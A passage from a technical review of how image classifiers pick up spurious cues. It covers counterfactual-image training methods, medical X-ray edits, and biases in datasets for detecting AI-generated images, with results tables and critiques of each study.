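They tested CFKD on five tasks. For four of them, they set the cue's strength to 0.96 on a scale from 0 (no link with the label) to 1 (a perfect link), and used 1,000 images. With equally common classes, that means the cue agrees with the label in 98% of images and leaves only about 20 exceptions. The fifth task used images of follicles in rat ovaries, where size and type are linked naturally. A rule based on size alone would classify 82% of those images correctly. The table gives average accuracy over the four groups, each counted equally:

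| Task | Cue | Before | After CFKD | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background | 51.1% | 94.5% | 78.6% |
| Smiling | Copyright tag | 51.3% | 79.6% | 68.7% |
| Blond hair | Gender | 72.7% | 79.1% | 77.5% |
| Tumour in lymph-node tissue | Hospital | 55.3% | 78.7% | 81.3% |
| Type of follicle | Size of follicle | 65.9% | 83.9% | 79.8% |

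Bender and colleagues point out that the competing methods had the advantage of perfect group labels. But CFKD had an advantage too in most experiments, because its teacher was an "oracle", a second network trained on data without the artificial link between cue and label. Anyone who had such a network could use it instead of the student. These results therefore show how well CFKD can pass on a teacher's knowledge. The experiment with a human teacher is closer to practical use.

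That experiment used the small squares with a cue strength of 0.6, or 80% agreement, and one round of CFKD. It compared four teachers: an oracle, a person, a program that checked whether the edit had changed the right part of the image, and a teacher that decided at random. The first three improved the student, and the oracle improved it most. The random teacher reduced the student to guessing, presumably because it gave wrong labels to many images whose square really had changed. The improvement therefore depended on the judgements and not just on extra images. However, judging the brightness of a square is much easier than judging the cells of a follicle.

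CFKD still worked when the cue and the label agreed in every training image. Methods that give more weight to rare groups need some images where the two disagree, but a generator can create those images.

The result also depends on the generator. The main experiments used SCE. When the team replaced it with FastDiME, which Weng and colleagues had used for pacemakers, accuracy still reached 88.1% on the squares but fell to 50.8% on the tumour task, below that of the untreated student. The team attributes such failures to generators that tend to change small features, leave the edit unfinished, or produce too little variety.

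### What faster generators change

SCE needs about 50 seconds per image because it repeatedly adjusts each edit using gradients. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, October 2026) presents DiDAE, a generator that avoids these repeated adjustments. A pretrained vision model turns the image into a list of numbers. DiDAE shifts the list along one direction, which might represent hair colour, staying within the range found in real images. A diffusion model then generates the edited image.

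DiDAE produced 47.8 images per second on the squares, 14.3 on portraits and 0.35 on tissue slides, compared with about 0.02 for SCE on all three. At these rates, generating 1,000 images of squares takes 21 seconds with DiDAE and nearly 14 hours with SCE.

The teacher also has less work to do. All edits along one direction should change the same thing, so the teacher can judge the whole direction from one collage. With 20 directions, five students and 200 edits for each combination, a teacher would make 20 decisions instead of 20,000.

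To compare results, the team reports the share of the student's remaining error that CFKD removes:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy after} - \text{accuracy before}}{100\% - \text{accuracy before}}.$$

Judging whole directions did not reduce the gain on the squares, but on blond hair the gain fell from 32.7% to 20.9% because some directions mixed several features. DiDAE's faster edits did not always produce larger gains. With an oracle judging each image, SCE gained 90.6% on the squares, compared with 77.0% for DiDAE, while on blond hair DiDAE led by 35.5% to 23.4%. DiDAE also led on the tumour task, by 35.0% to 22.2%, but its result there varied by about 10 points between runs, and SCE was run only once.

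The speed also makes it practical to search for unknown cues. The team edited images along many directions and counted how often each direction changed a classifier's decision. For a network that distinguished freight cars from passenger cars, the search found graffiti, a cue earlier researchers had reported, and a new one, rail tracks. One round of CFKD on the tracks raised average group accuracy from 96.4% to 97.2%. This gain reflects very few errors, since the original network had misclassified only one of 28 freight cars and one of 17 passenger cars with tracks.

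The edits were also imperfect. Many "tracks" edits redrew the whole scene, often leaving an empty track that the network classified as a freight car. Such an edit changes the cue but also removes the core feature. If the teacher approves the direction as a whole, an empty track can enter the training set with the label "passenger car".

### Training on the target label

CFKD gives an edited image its old label if only the cue has changed. *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (Sadiku, Chitranshi and colleagues, May 2025) reported success from instead giving every edited image the target label, without checking whether the core feature had changed.

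Starting from an image $x$ and a target label $\tilde{y}$, their method looks for the image $x'$ that minimises

$$\lVert x'-x\rVert_2^2 + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}(x',\tilde{y}) - \tau\,\hat{q}(x',\tilde{y}) + \beta\,\lVert x'-x\rVert_0.$$

The first term keeps the change small, and the second pushes a trained classifier's prediction towards the target label. The third favours "plausible" images, meaning those that look typical of the target class. The last limits the number of values that change.

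The team then trained a pretrained ResNet50 on the edited images alone and tested it on ordinary ones. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 76.05%, compared with 64.97% after standard training, while its average accuracy fell from 87.56% to 86.54%. Training on edits made without the plausibility term gave worst-group accuracies between 56.58% and 63.04%. "Removes" in the title is too strong, since a gap of about ten points remained between the average and the worst group. The team reports an advantage over standard training on Waterbirds but not on a second dataset of large and small dogs.

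The edits are so faint that the paper magnifies them 40 times to make them visible. A human teacher would see the same bird in both images, so CFKD would return almost all the edited images with their old labels. The two methods would give these images opposite labels.

Both can still work, because they use the images differently. CFKD adds its edits to the original data, where the cue still predicts the label, and needs the old labels to counteract it. Sadiku and colleagues leave the originals out and say that they chose the target labels at random. With random labels, neither the original bird nor the original background predicts the label, and the network can learn only from the edits. (Their formal definition instead requires the target to differ from the true label. With two classes, that would reverse the original links rather than remove them.)

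The edits come from a classifier that may rely on backgrounds, so they could teach the same shortcut again. The Waterbirds result suggests that the plausible edits contained enough information about birds to avoid this, but it doesn't explain why they did. It also doesn't show that a teacher's filtering is unnecessary when the edits are large enough to see and the original images stay in the training set.

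### RoentMod: adding a disease to an X-ray

Changing both the core feature and the label is useful when a network uses one disease as a cue for another. Sick patients often have several conditions, so a network can learn to raise its estimate for every disease when it detects any of them. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) introduced an editor that adds a disease to a chest X-ray in response to a written prompt. The editor combines an existing chest X-ray generator with a general image-editing method and needs no further training.

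A radiologist and a radiology resident examined 800 edited images and found about 93% realistic. Six of the eight requested conditions appeared in 89% to 99% of the images meant to show them. The team dropped the other two, emphysema and lung nodules, partly because they appeared in only 76% and 70%. The two reviewers saw no real images for comparison, so the realism score may be too high.

Four published models failed a test in which RoentMod added one disease to a normal X-ray. Their scores rose for other diseases too, and one model's scores for pneumonia and for fluid in the lungs rose by 58 to 75 percentiles. Some of these increases may have been correct, because RoentMod often also enlarged the heart. This happened in 92% of images prompted for fluid in the lungs and in 35% to 50% of those prompted for other conditions.

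This side effect would also have produced wrong training labels, so the team used the readers' findings as labels. An image prompted for fluid in the lungs, for example, was labelled 92% likely to show an enlarged heart. Such labels are right on average, but they don't show which individual images contain the unwanted change.

A network trained on 65,315 real X-rays and 136,000 synthetic ones had an AUC 3% to 19% higher than a network trained only on real images from the same source. These tests used new images from that source and from the hospital whose X-rays were used to train the generator. On outside data, its AUC was 1% to 11% higher for five of the six diseases. The larger training set may account for part of the gain, since the comparison network was not given an equal number of additional images.

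The new network also responded much less to added diseases, but it learned a weaker shortcut in the opposite direction. Each edit had added only one disease, so the network tended to underestimate a disease when another was already present. Cooke and colleagues suggest adding several diseases to the same image.

A generator can also leave traces that a network learns to use as a cue. In RoentMod's synthetic collection, 160,000 of the 170,000 images had an added disease, so a network could associate signs of editing with illness. Cooke and colleagues warn that edits may contain changes that human readers can't see. Performance on real X-rays still improved, which shows that such traces did not outweigh the benefits. Traces matter more when the label is "real" or "generated", so fake-image detectors need carefully matched images of both kinds.

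### Changing the view and keeping the diagnosis

Xing and colleagues used the other kind of edit in September 2026. They trained networks to detect fluid around the lungs, and the cue was whether the X-rays had passed through the patient from back to front or from front to back. In their most strongly biased training set, 81.0% of the back-to-front images showed fluid, compared with 0.6% of the front-to-back images. Just 31 of the set's 5,904 images were front-to-back views that showed fluid.

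For each training image, RadCF made a copy with the other view and the same diagnosis. It compared this with two common remedies: upsampling, which repeats images from the rare combinations of view and diagnosis, and ordinary augmentation, which crops, rotates, recolours or partly erases images. All three doubled the size of the training set.

The change rate is the share of test images whose diagnosis changed when the team edited only the view:

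| Training | Weakest bias | Medium bias | Strongest bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.070 | 0.253 | 0.593 |
| Upsampling | 0.214 | 0.307 | 0.468 |
| Ordinary augmentation | 0.088 | 0.263 | 0.655 |
| Counterfactual images | 0.085 | 0.101 | 0.115 |

Under the strongest bias, the edited images reduced the change rate from 0.593 to 0.115. The untreated figure has a standard deviation of 0.197 across five training runs, but the difference is still large. Upsampling only repeated the same few exceptions, which a network can memorise. Ordinary augmentation doesn't change the view, so it left the link between view and diagnosis intact.

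A network might achieve a low change rate by learning to ignore one generator's edits while still using the view in real X-rays. To reduce this risk, the team made the training images with one version of the generator and the test edits with another. But the two versions are closely related and may leave some of the same traces in the images.

Some of the edits may also have altered the diagnosis. A separate classifier still gave the original answer about fluid for 72.6% of the images after RadCF changed the view, 80.7% after it changed the patient's sex and 82.7% after it changed the patient's age. The classifier makes mistakes on real images too, but the lower figure for view suggests that these edits sometimes added, removed or hid fluid. Those copies would enter the training set with the wrong label.

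Training on the edited images hardly changed the AUC on real test images under the strongest bias, which was 0.703 without a remedy and 0.712 with the edited images. That test set contained the same bias, so using the view still improved a network's score. A test on real X-rays in which view and diagnosis are unrelated would show more directly whether the lower change rate leads to better diagnoses.

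## Image forensics: what fake-image detectors learn, and how matched images correct it

A forensic trace is a regularity that the making of an image leaves in its pixels. A generator's traces are the core feature for a network that has to tell generated images from photographs, but they are a nuisance in edited X-rays, where a network might use them as a cue for illness. Generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older kind of image generator, enlarge a small grid step by step, which leaves faint periodic patterns in the image's spatial frequencies. Diffusion models leave subtler traces that vary more between generators. Many diffusion models work on a compressed code and use a decoder to turn it into a picture, so the decoder leaves traces too.

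People can rarely see such traces, so dataset builders can easily introduce a stronger difference between real and fake images without noticing. Guillaro, Zingarini and colleagues (2024), in *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection*, date the problem to at least 2013, when researchers recognised that a collection of photographs had used different JPEG quality settings for forged and untouched images.

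### File format and image size

GenImage, a standard collection for training and testing detectors, combines ImageNet's photographs with about as many pictures from eight generators. The photographs are JPEG files, most saved at quality 96 out of 100, while the generated pictures are PNG files, which lose no detail. *Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) found similar mismatches in five other collections and used GenImage to test whether detectors exploit them.

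They trained ResNet50 detectors on GenImage and then compressed the test images. At quality 95, average accuracy across the generators was 53.9%, little better than guessing. Almost all the errors were generated pictures that the detectors mistook for photographs. Compression may also destroy the generators' traces, so this result alone doesn't prove that the detectors used compression as a cue. The team therefore repeated the test with initially uncompressed photographs, which have no such traces. A detector trained on pictures from the generator Midjourney had learned to treat compression as a sign of a real photograph. It recognised 80.5% of these photographs as real before compression, 94.8% at quality 95 and 100% at quality 60.

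Image size was also a cue. Each generator in GenImage produces square images of a single size, from 128 to 1,024 pixels on a side, while the photographs vary in size. The detectors resize every image to 224 × 224 pixels, but resizing leaves traces that depend on how much the image was resized. A detector trained on BigGAN's 128-pixel images classified most photographs correctly but did badly on very small ones.

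To remove both cues, Grommelt and colleagues kept only photographs saved at quality 96 and measuring 450 to 550 pixels on each side. They matched these with 512-pixel generated images compressed at the same quality, and used equal numbers of real and generated images for each subject. This cut the training set from about 320,000 images to 75,000, but average accuracy across the eight generators rose from 71.7% to 82.7% for ResNet50 and from 74.1% to 85.8% for Swin-T, a transformer.

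But detectors trained on Stable Diffusion pictures lost about 7 points of accuracy on pictures from Wukong, which are the same size, so some of their earlier success had probably come from the size cue. The overall gain is harder to explain, since every part of GenImage has the same format mismatch, and a detector that relies on that mismatch should do well on new generators too. Grommelt and colleagues suggest that diffusion models trained on JPEG files imitate compression traces. A biased detector may then learn to tell real compression from one generator's imitation of it, which helps little with another generator.

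Many researchers randomly compress training images to make detectors more robust. This weakens the cue but doesn't remove it, because the photographs have then been compressed twice and the generated pictures only once, and a second compression changes an image further.

### Cues in the test images

A format difference can also make test results hard to interpret. In *Fusion Under Component Failure*, Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026) tested existing detectors on 2,000 faces, half photographs and half generated by StyleGAN. All were JPEG files of the same size. The team later examined the file headers, which list how coarsely the compression rounds off each frequency. Among the 250 images they checked from each class, all the photographs shared one list and all the generated faces shared another, so a program could separate those images using the headers alone.

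The best detector had an AUC of 0.996 on the faces, but its result on 80 screenshots was indistinguishable from chance. It may have failed because the screenshots were an unfamiliar kind of image, or because it had relied on compression differences that they lacked. Singh and colleagues did not resave all the faces with uniform settings and repeat the test, so the effect of these differences on accuracy is unknown. Because the detector was trained on other images, the differences could have helped it only if its training data also linked heavier compression with real photographs.

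An obvious cue can also have little effect on detectors. In *Déjà VAE*, Pandey (2026) examined Chameleon, a benchmark of images collected from the web. All 14,863 of its real images are exactly 500 pixels wide, but only one of its 11,170 generated images is, so width alone would give an almost perfect score. Pandey gave the generated images the dimensions of real ones and used a control set to measure the effect of the extra resizing and compression separately. Removing the size cue lowered the detectors' scores by at most about 4 points, because they first resize or crop every image to a fixed square. The extra resizing and compression lowered scores by 5 to 11 points.

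A format cue can seem to help even a detector that was not trained on real and fake images. Some methods pass an image through an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses the image into a code and rebuilds it, and measure how much the image changes. Generated pictures tend to change less. In *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, Zhou and Wang (2026) tested this score on 1,500 images from GenImage. In one version, the AUC rose from 0.740 to 0.762 after heavy compression. The photographs had already been through JPEG compression, so further compression initially harmed them less than the generated pictures, which made compression seem to help detection.

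When Zhou and Wang first saved every image at quality 95, the score still rose under heavy compression, from 0.749 to 0.760, but by half as much as before. Almost all of that rise came from BigGAN. Other versions of the score got worse under compression, as expected. Saving all the images in the same way changed the score without heavy compression by only 0.009, so a test on ordinary files would have missed the problem, which affected only the measurement of robustness.

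### Subject matter

Real and generated images can also differ in what they show. Guillaro and colleagues tested published detectors on images that the same generator had made from two different collections of photographs. Changing only the source collection sometimes moved a detector's scores from "real" to "fake" or the reverse. The scores therefore depended on something other than the generator, though the comparison doesn't isolate the cue, because the collections differ in more than subject matter.

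*When Detectors Forget Forensics* (2026) proposes an explanation for why content influences detectors. Many detectors start from a general vision model that has already learned to organise images by what they show. Fine-tuning for forensics leaves part of this organisation in place, and the detector falls back on it when images come from a new source. The paper calls this semantic fallback.

A network can represent an image's subject without using it to decide whether the image is fake, so the paper also tests whether this information affects accuracy. Detectors failed more often on images whose representations had a stronger content-related part. Weakening that part improved detection on new kinds of images, even for a simple linear classifier. The second result is better evidence that content information causes errors, because the first could also arise if images with prominent content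 happened to be harder to classify.

### B-Free: making each fake from a photograph

Selecting photographs to match the generated pictures, as Grommelt and colleagues did, discards most of the data and works only for properties that someone has thought to match. Another approach is to make each fake from a photograph, so that the two share their content. B-Free, a training method from Guillaro and colleagues, does this with 51,517 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes.

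The generator is a version of Stable Diffusion 2.1 made for inpainting, or filling in the region of an image marked by a mask. If the mask is empty, the model regenerates the whole photograph with the same content. The result passes through the generator's denoising steps and decoder, so it carries traces of both.

The team also used the generator to make two versions of each photograph with an object replaced. In one, the new object belongs to the same category and fills the old one's outline. In the other, it belongs to a different category, and the generator gets a rectangular area to allow for its shape. The generator alters the whole image in both cases, so the team made another copy of each fake with the original background pixels restored. They did the same for the plain regeneration, which gave six fakes for each photograph, or 309,102 in all. They trained the detector on equal numbers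 of real and fake images, and randomly blurred and compressed both kinds. The detector worked on large crops because shrinking the images would have weakened the generator's traces.

The next table compares ways of making the fakes. Each row is an average over ten test sets of images from recent generators and social networks. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on real and fake images.

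| Fakes used in training | AUC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Generated from text descriptions of the photographs | 0.935 | 61.9% |
| Autoencoder copies of the photographs | 0.946 | 80.7% |
| Autoencoder copies and replaced objects | 0.955 | 83.9% |
| Full regeneration | 0.947 | 81.4% |
| Full regeneration and objects replaced within a category | 0.980 | 92.2% |
| The same, with objects from other categories too | 0.990 | 95.2% |
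| The same, with scaling, noise and other alterations | 0.993 | 96.4% |

The detector in the first row has a high AUC but low accuracy because it usually gave fakes higher scores than photographs, but many scores fell on the wrong side of the fixed threshold. Exact copies raised accuracy by about 19 points and the AUC by only 0.011, so they mainly moved scores to the right side of the threshold. The denoising steps added less than one point by themselves. Adding replaced objects to fully regenerated images helped far more, perhaps because a detector then has to recognise generated pixels next to real ones.

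B-Free averaged 96.3% on ten test sets, while the best of 15 other published detectors averaged 75.6%. Those detectors had learned from different data, often from much older generators, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of matching alone. For a more direct comparison, Guillaro and colleagues trained an existing detector, RINE, on three datasets. Its accuracy was 65.0% after training with fakes from an early GAN, 75.7% with fakes from a latent diffusion model and 83.2% with the B-Free data. On another collection, FakeInversion, B-Free scored 86.2% and another detector scored 96.1%.

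The name "bias-free" is too strong, because all the fakes come from one generator. The team expects the detector to fail on future generators that produce images in a completely different way.

### Déjà VAE: a photograph, its copy and a blurred twin

Two methods from 2025 match real and fake images still more closely by leaving out the denoising steps. As Pandey describes it, AlignedForensics uses photographs as its real images and autoencoder copies of them as its fakes. DDA also aligns the fine detail of each copy with that of the photograph and mixes pixels between the two. These copies work as training fakes because every picture from a latent diffusion model also passes through an autoencoder's decoder.

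An autoencoder copy differs from its photograph in more than the decoder's traces, however. It is also slightly smoother, so a detector could learn that soft images are fake. Pandey's own method adds another image to block this cue. Each of 5,000 photographs produces three training images:

| Training image | Subject and size | JPEG quality | Fine detail | Autoencoder trace | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
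| The photograph | Same | Same | Full | No | Real |
| Its autoencoder copy | Same | Same | Reduced | Yes | Fake |
| The photograph, blurred | Same | Same | Reduced | No | Real |

The copy has the same subject and size as the original photograph, so a detector can't use either to tell real from fake. Pandey compresses all three images once more as JPEGs at the same quality, drawn at random between 70 and 100 for each photograph, so the quality setting doesn't predict the label. The blurred photograph differs from the original as much as the copy does, by a standard measure of pixel error. It is labeled real, so a detector can't identify a fake by softness alone.

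In counterfactual terms, the autoencoder copy changes the core feature and flips the label, while the blurred photograph changes a cue and keeps the label. Softness is still somewhat informative because all the sharp training images are real. A rule that called every soft image fake would be right about two of the three images, and only a rule based on the autoencoder trace would be right about all three.

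Training on the blurred images greatly reduced false alarms on blurred photographs. Pandey set each detector to flag 5% of ordinary photographs and then tested it on photographs with mild blur. The main version, which reads only the image, flagged 5.0% of the blurred GenImage photographs when trained with the blurred images and 29.8% when trained without them. For a version that also compares the image with its autoencoder copy, removing the blurred training images raised the false-alarm rate from 4.0% to 39.9%, although it also raised the share of fakes caught by 8.6 percentage points.

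The correction may have introduced a weaker cue in the opposite direction. Every training image with this kind of blur is real, so a detector could learn to treat blur as a sign that an image is real. Blurring generated pictures lowered the main version's detection rate from 87.9% to 61.1%, while the rate for SimLBR, a detector trained on 162,000 generated pictures, fell from 85.8% to 77.7%. The training images can't be the only cause, since a related score that uses no training also rated blurred images as more real. One way to test how much of the effect comes from training would be to add blurred copies of the fakes to the training set.

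On clean GenImage pictures, the main version caught 87.5% of fakes at a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, against 85.3% for SimLBR. This is a strong result for a detector trained without any finished generated pictures. On Chameleon, the main version caught only 33.9%, against 84.0% for SimLBR. Resizing and compression explain part of the drop. In a controlled test, shrinking images by a quarter and saving them at JPEG quality 75 lowered the main version's score by 22.5 points.

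Results on another benchmark, Synthbuster, depended on how Pandey matched the real test images to the size of the generated ones. His main version led SimLBR by 4.4 points when he shrank whole photographs, but trailed it by 9.7 points when he cropped them instead. Neither method is neutral, because shrinking changes the pixels and cropping keeps only a small part of the scene.

The remaining trace is also very specific. Pandey measured how little each picture changed when it passed through different autoencoders, again without training. Across four versions of Stable Diffusion, this test caught 94% to 100% of the pictures when it used the generator's exact decoder, but only 7% to 42% when it used a near-identical one. For SDXL, he first tried the wrong one of two published autoencoders and caught 7% of the pictures. He identified the right one, which caught all of them, only after the planned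 test had failed. Closely matched training data can therefore lead a detector to rely on a real trace of generation that is of little use for detecting another generator's pictures.

### An objection to reconstructed fakes

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?*, point out that a reconstructed photograph is produced differently from a generated picture. Reconstruction first encodes a real image and sometimes adds noise, whereas ordinary generation only removes noise and decodes the result. A detector trained on reconstructions can learn traces of the extra steps, or of the particular model that made the copies.

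Their alternative, SaySee, trains on no fakes at all. It uses a vision-language model, which represents images and texts as lists of numbers that can be compared. The difference between the representations of phrases such as "an AI-generated painting" and "a painting made by a human artist" gives a direction $w$. The score for an image with representation $z$ is

$$s = z \cdot w - b(z),$$

where $b(z)$ corrects for the image's format, type and content. To measure the effect of format, the team saved the same real photographs in 133 combinations of size and compression and recorded how far each one moved the score. The method estimates the format of a new image from its representation and subtracts the corresponding shift.

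SaySee averaged an AUC of 0.982 across 24 test sets, compared with 0.940 for the best existing detector. With the least favourable pairing of real and fake formats, the figures were 0.946 and 0.911. This suggests that matched fakes aren't the only way to reduce the influence of format. But the correction assumes that a format shifts the scores of fakes as much as those of photographs. The direction also comes from what the vision-language model learned about "AI-generated" images on the web, including their usual subjects. Before the corrections, real 3D renderings scored nearly as high as generated pictures, so Xu and colleagues write the image's type and subject into both phrases.

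### Stay-Positive: ignoring signs of a real photograph

A detector can also treat a cue as evidence that an image is real, as the GenImage detectors did with compression. Rajan and Lee (2025), in *Stay-Positive*, argue that a detector should ignore all such evidence. On their view, an image is fake if it contains a generator's traces and real if it doesn't.

They apply this rule to the last layer of a trained detector. The earlier layers produce features $h_i$, none of which can be negative, and the last layer adds them up:

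$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i h_i + b.$$

A feature with a positive weight $w_i$ makes the detector more likely to label the image "fake", and one with a negative weight makes it more likely to label the image "real". Rajan and Lee freeze the earlier layers and train a new last layer from zero. After every training step, they set any negative weight to zero.

Suppose that a generator's trace has a weight of 3, a compression trace has a weight of −4, and $b$ is −1. An ordinary fake with $h = 1$ for the generator's trace scores 2, so the detector calls it fake. The same picture after compression scores $3 - 4 - 1 = -2$ and passes as real. If the compression weight can't fall below zero, the picture still scores 2. (These numbers are invented, and retraining would change the other weights too.)

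The compression cue in their main example comes from WEBP, a common web image format. Two existing detectors were trained on photographs that had been compressed as WEBP and then saved as PNG, so the file type no longer showed the earlier compression. Both detectors mistook WEBP-compressed fakes for photographs. One of them had been trained on autoencoder copies of the same photographs, but these copies lacked the WEBP traces. Copying a photograph may therefore not preserve its format traces, which is a good reason to recompress the original and the copy with the same settings, as Pandey does.

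The new last layer made both detectors much more robust to WEBP. It also helped with pictures that had not been compressed or resized after generation. On pictures from the generator FLUX, average precision, which is high when a detector ranks fakes above real images, rose from 57.3% to 99.3% for one detector and from 80.6% to 90.5% for the other. The detectors had probably learned to associate fine detail with photographs because older generators rendered it badly. FLUX renders it well, so they classified its pictures as real.

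The gains were larger for photographs with partly regenerated content. When inpainting covered half of each edited image's pixels, the first detector's average precision rose from 6.1% to 97.5%. Random ranking would give about 4.8% on this set of 300 edited and 6,000 real images, so the original detector was barely better than chance. The real half of each edited image had outweighed the traces of inpainting in the other half.

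Stay-Positive doesn't require new images or prior identification of the cue. But it removes only cues that count as evidence for "real". When Rajan and Lee enlarged photographs, the retrained detector still became more likely to call them fake, because it associated enlargement with generation. A network can also treat the absence of a cue found in real photographs as evidence that an image is fake. Rajan and Lee suspect this happened when they applied the constraint to the whole network, which reduced accuracy on real images. They therefore retrain only the last layer, although the frozen layers may already contain features that detect such absences.

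### When object outlines become the cue

Some forensic models mark the edited part of an image. They train on masks of the changed pixels, and the shape of a mask can become a cue. In most datasets, the edits usually cover whole objects, so the edge of the edit follows the outline of a person or a chair. Many of these models also start from segmentation networks already trained to trace such outlines.

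In *GAP-SAM*, Yan, Shan and colleagues (2026) call the resulting error "boundary adhesion". The model finds roughly the right area but extends or shrinks the region it marks to fit the nearest object. If a regenerated rectangle covers half a sofa, the model may mark the whole sofa.

The team built a training set, COCO-ControlNet, in which some edits fill random shapes. The generator also receives the edges or depth map of the original photograph, so the new content follows the old layout. All seven existing models retrained on this set did better on average on images from other sources. Because the set changed both the masks and how the content was generated, the results don't show how much of the improvement came from weaker outline cues.

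Matching the images even more closely made the results worse. The team replaced the marked region with the same region from an autoencoder copy, which left the content almost unchanged. They then trained two models, CoDE and MaskCLIP, on this data and on COCO-ControlNet, using the same source photographs and masks for both. On five test sets from other sources, CoDE had a pixel-level F1 score of 44.6% with the autoencoder regions and 61.4% with COCO-ControlNet. MaskCLIP scored 48.7% and 55.2%. Real inpainting leaves traces that depend on the surrounding pixels, the edge of the mask and the repeated denoising steps. An autoencoder copy lacks these traces, so the closer match removed cues but trained the models on the wrong trace.

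GAP-SAM compares the whole image with its autoencoder copy and summarises the difference in one list of numbers, which adjusts a segmentation network before it draws the mask. The list contains no locations, so it can't supply an outline. With all models trained on COCO-ControlNet, GAP-SAM had an average F1 score of 79.8% over six test sets, against 67.2% for the best competitor. One of the six came from the same source as the training data, but the average lead on the other five was about as large. The lead ranged from less than one point on UltraEdit to more than 14 points on OpenSDI. Yan and colleagues attribute the gain to weaker boundary adhesion, but a higher F1 score could also come from finding more edits. Comparing edits that follow outlines with edits that cut across them would test the explanation directly.

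*GIFTBench* (Dou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the labels that such comparisons need. It labels 115,013 edited images by how the edit was made, whether it changed an object, part of an object or the background, and whether it added, removed or replaced something. On unfamiliar kinds of edit, models mostly missed edited pixels and seldom marked untouched ones. Models trained on removals missed more of the interior of an edit, while those trained on replacements missed more of its edge. This suggests that they relied on different parts of the edit, but the groups of edits differ in other ways too. Background edits, for instance, tend to be larger and have weaker edges.

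Training the TruFor model on all of GIFTBench raised its average F1 score on twelve outside datasets from 42% to 56%. Its score rose from 32% to 92% on AutoSplice, a set of AI edits, but fell from 72% to 64% on CASIA, an older set of conventional edits. Training on a wider range of edits helps most when it includes the kind of edit the model will be used to detect.

Edited photographs are also difficult for detectors that only classify images as real or fake. Inpainting usually alters the whole image slightly, so a detector can detect the processing without finding the new object. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) tested detectors on images in which only a local region was generated, and found that the performance of even those based on image content collapsed. B-Free's training data includes fakes whose original backgrounds have been restored, so its detector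 can't depend on traces that cover the whole image.

### Do a detector's explanations depend on the image?

A multimodal model can give reasons for calling an image fake, such as inconsistent lighting or a distorted ear. These reasons may be accurate, invented, or general enough to fit almost any portrait. Even accurate reasons may not have influenced the model's verdict.

In *Beyond Generation*, Salamon, Franqueira and Li (2026) asked six multimodal models to judge whether each of ten portraits was a real photograph, as five were, and to explain each verdict. Each model judged every portrait five times. One of the researchers then checked the explanations against the images. Of the 48 usable responses from each model, GPT-5.2 gave a correct verdict with a reasonable explanation in 45 and GPT-4o in 28. The researcher found no invented flaws in the explanations, which the paper takes as a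 sign of genuine forensic reasoning.

That conclusion goes too far. Ten portraits is a very small sample, and the team acknowledges that a single checker may be biased. The audit used the label "hallucination" only when the verdict was right and the evidence wrong, so if a model called a real photograph fake because of a flaw that wasn't there, the table would list an incorrect detection rather than a hallucination. Salamon and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which multimodal models confidently described distortions that did not exist.

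They also tested whether Gemini used SynthID, an invisible watermark in pictures from Google's generators, as a shortcut. Its accuracy was about 10% lower on pictures with the watermark than on those without it, the opposite of what a shortcut would produce. But they had disrupted the watermark by passing the pictures through another diffusion model, which may have added visible flaws that made the pictures easier to recognise, so the comparison doesn't isolate the watermark's effect.

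A simple test for stock explanations is to remove the verdicts, shuffle the explanations and ask someone to match them to the images. With ten images, stock explanations would produce about one correct match. This is a manual version of the matching measure for template answers. An explanation that describes the person in the picture and then adds a stock phrase about the lighting can still be matched to its image, so the test works better when all the images show the same subject.

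Pairs like those in B-Free are useful for checking a model's explanations, because the photograph and its regenerated copy show the same scene. If a model's explanation is that an earring in the copy is misshapen, a checker can compare it with the earring in the photograph. If the two look the same, the explanation can't account for different verdicts on the two images. The comparison still needs care, since regeneration can damage small details such as lettering.

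When a model correctly points out a flaw in a picture, a tester can check whether the flaw affected the verdict by repairing it and leaving the rest of the picture unchanged. If the model's confidence hardly changes, the flaw probably mattered little, although it may have been one of several reasons that were each enough for the verdict. The tester should make the repair with ordinary editing tools, because an image generator would add new traces.

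Edits with known masks allow a check on a larger scale. The tester compares how often the model flags the edited region with how often it flags the same kind of region in untouched photographs. If a model flags the hands in 65% of portraits with edited hands but also in 60% of untouched portraits, its explanations hardly depend on whether the hands were edited.

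## Staged curricula

A curriculum can change what a network learns without changing the data. Each step of gradient descent starts from the weights that earlier steps produced, and once the network can get right answers from one feature, the gradient for learning other features shrinks. The features it learns first therefore have an advantage.

The small linear model from the account of gradient descent shows how large this advantage can be. Its cue matches the label in 95% of examples and is ten times as strong as the core feature. When training shuffles everything together, the cue's contribution starts to grow at a rate of 0.45. Now suppose that training begins with a balanced subset, in which the cue matches the label half the time. The upward and downward pulls on the cue cancel, so only the core feature grows. If its contribution has reached 3 when the remaining examples arrive, each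 example pulls with a force of

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{3}} \approx 0.047,$$

and the cue starts to grow at a rate of $0.95 \times 0.047 - 0.05 \times 0.047 \approx 0.043$. That is less than a tenth of the original rate, so gradient starvation now holds back the cue instead of the core feature.

In a linear model this head start is temporary, because both orders lead to the same rule if training on the full data continues for long enough. A network with hidden layers can settle into different solutions depending on where it starts, and engineers usually stop training long before the order stops mattering.

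### Easy examples first

The best-known curriculum runs from easy to hard. *A Survey on Curriculum Learning* (Wang, Chen and Zhu, 2020) traces the idea to studies of how people train animals and to early work on robots, which learned to balance long, light poles before short, heavy ones. In a typical version, each training example gets a difficulty score, and the training set is sorted by that score. A schedule then sets how much of the sorted list the network can use at each stage. A reverse curriculum starts with the hardest examples.

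A common difficulty score is the loss of a reference model already trained on the same data. This score is misleading when the data contain a shortcut, because examples that fit the shortcut count as easy. For instance, a reference model that relies on backgrounds will have a low loss on waterbirds on water and a high loss on waterbirds on land.

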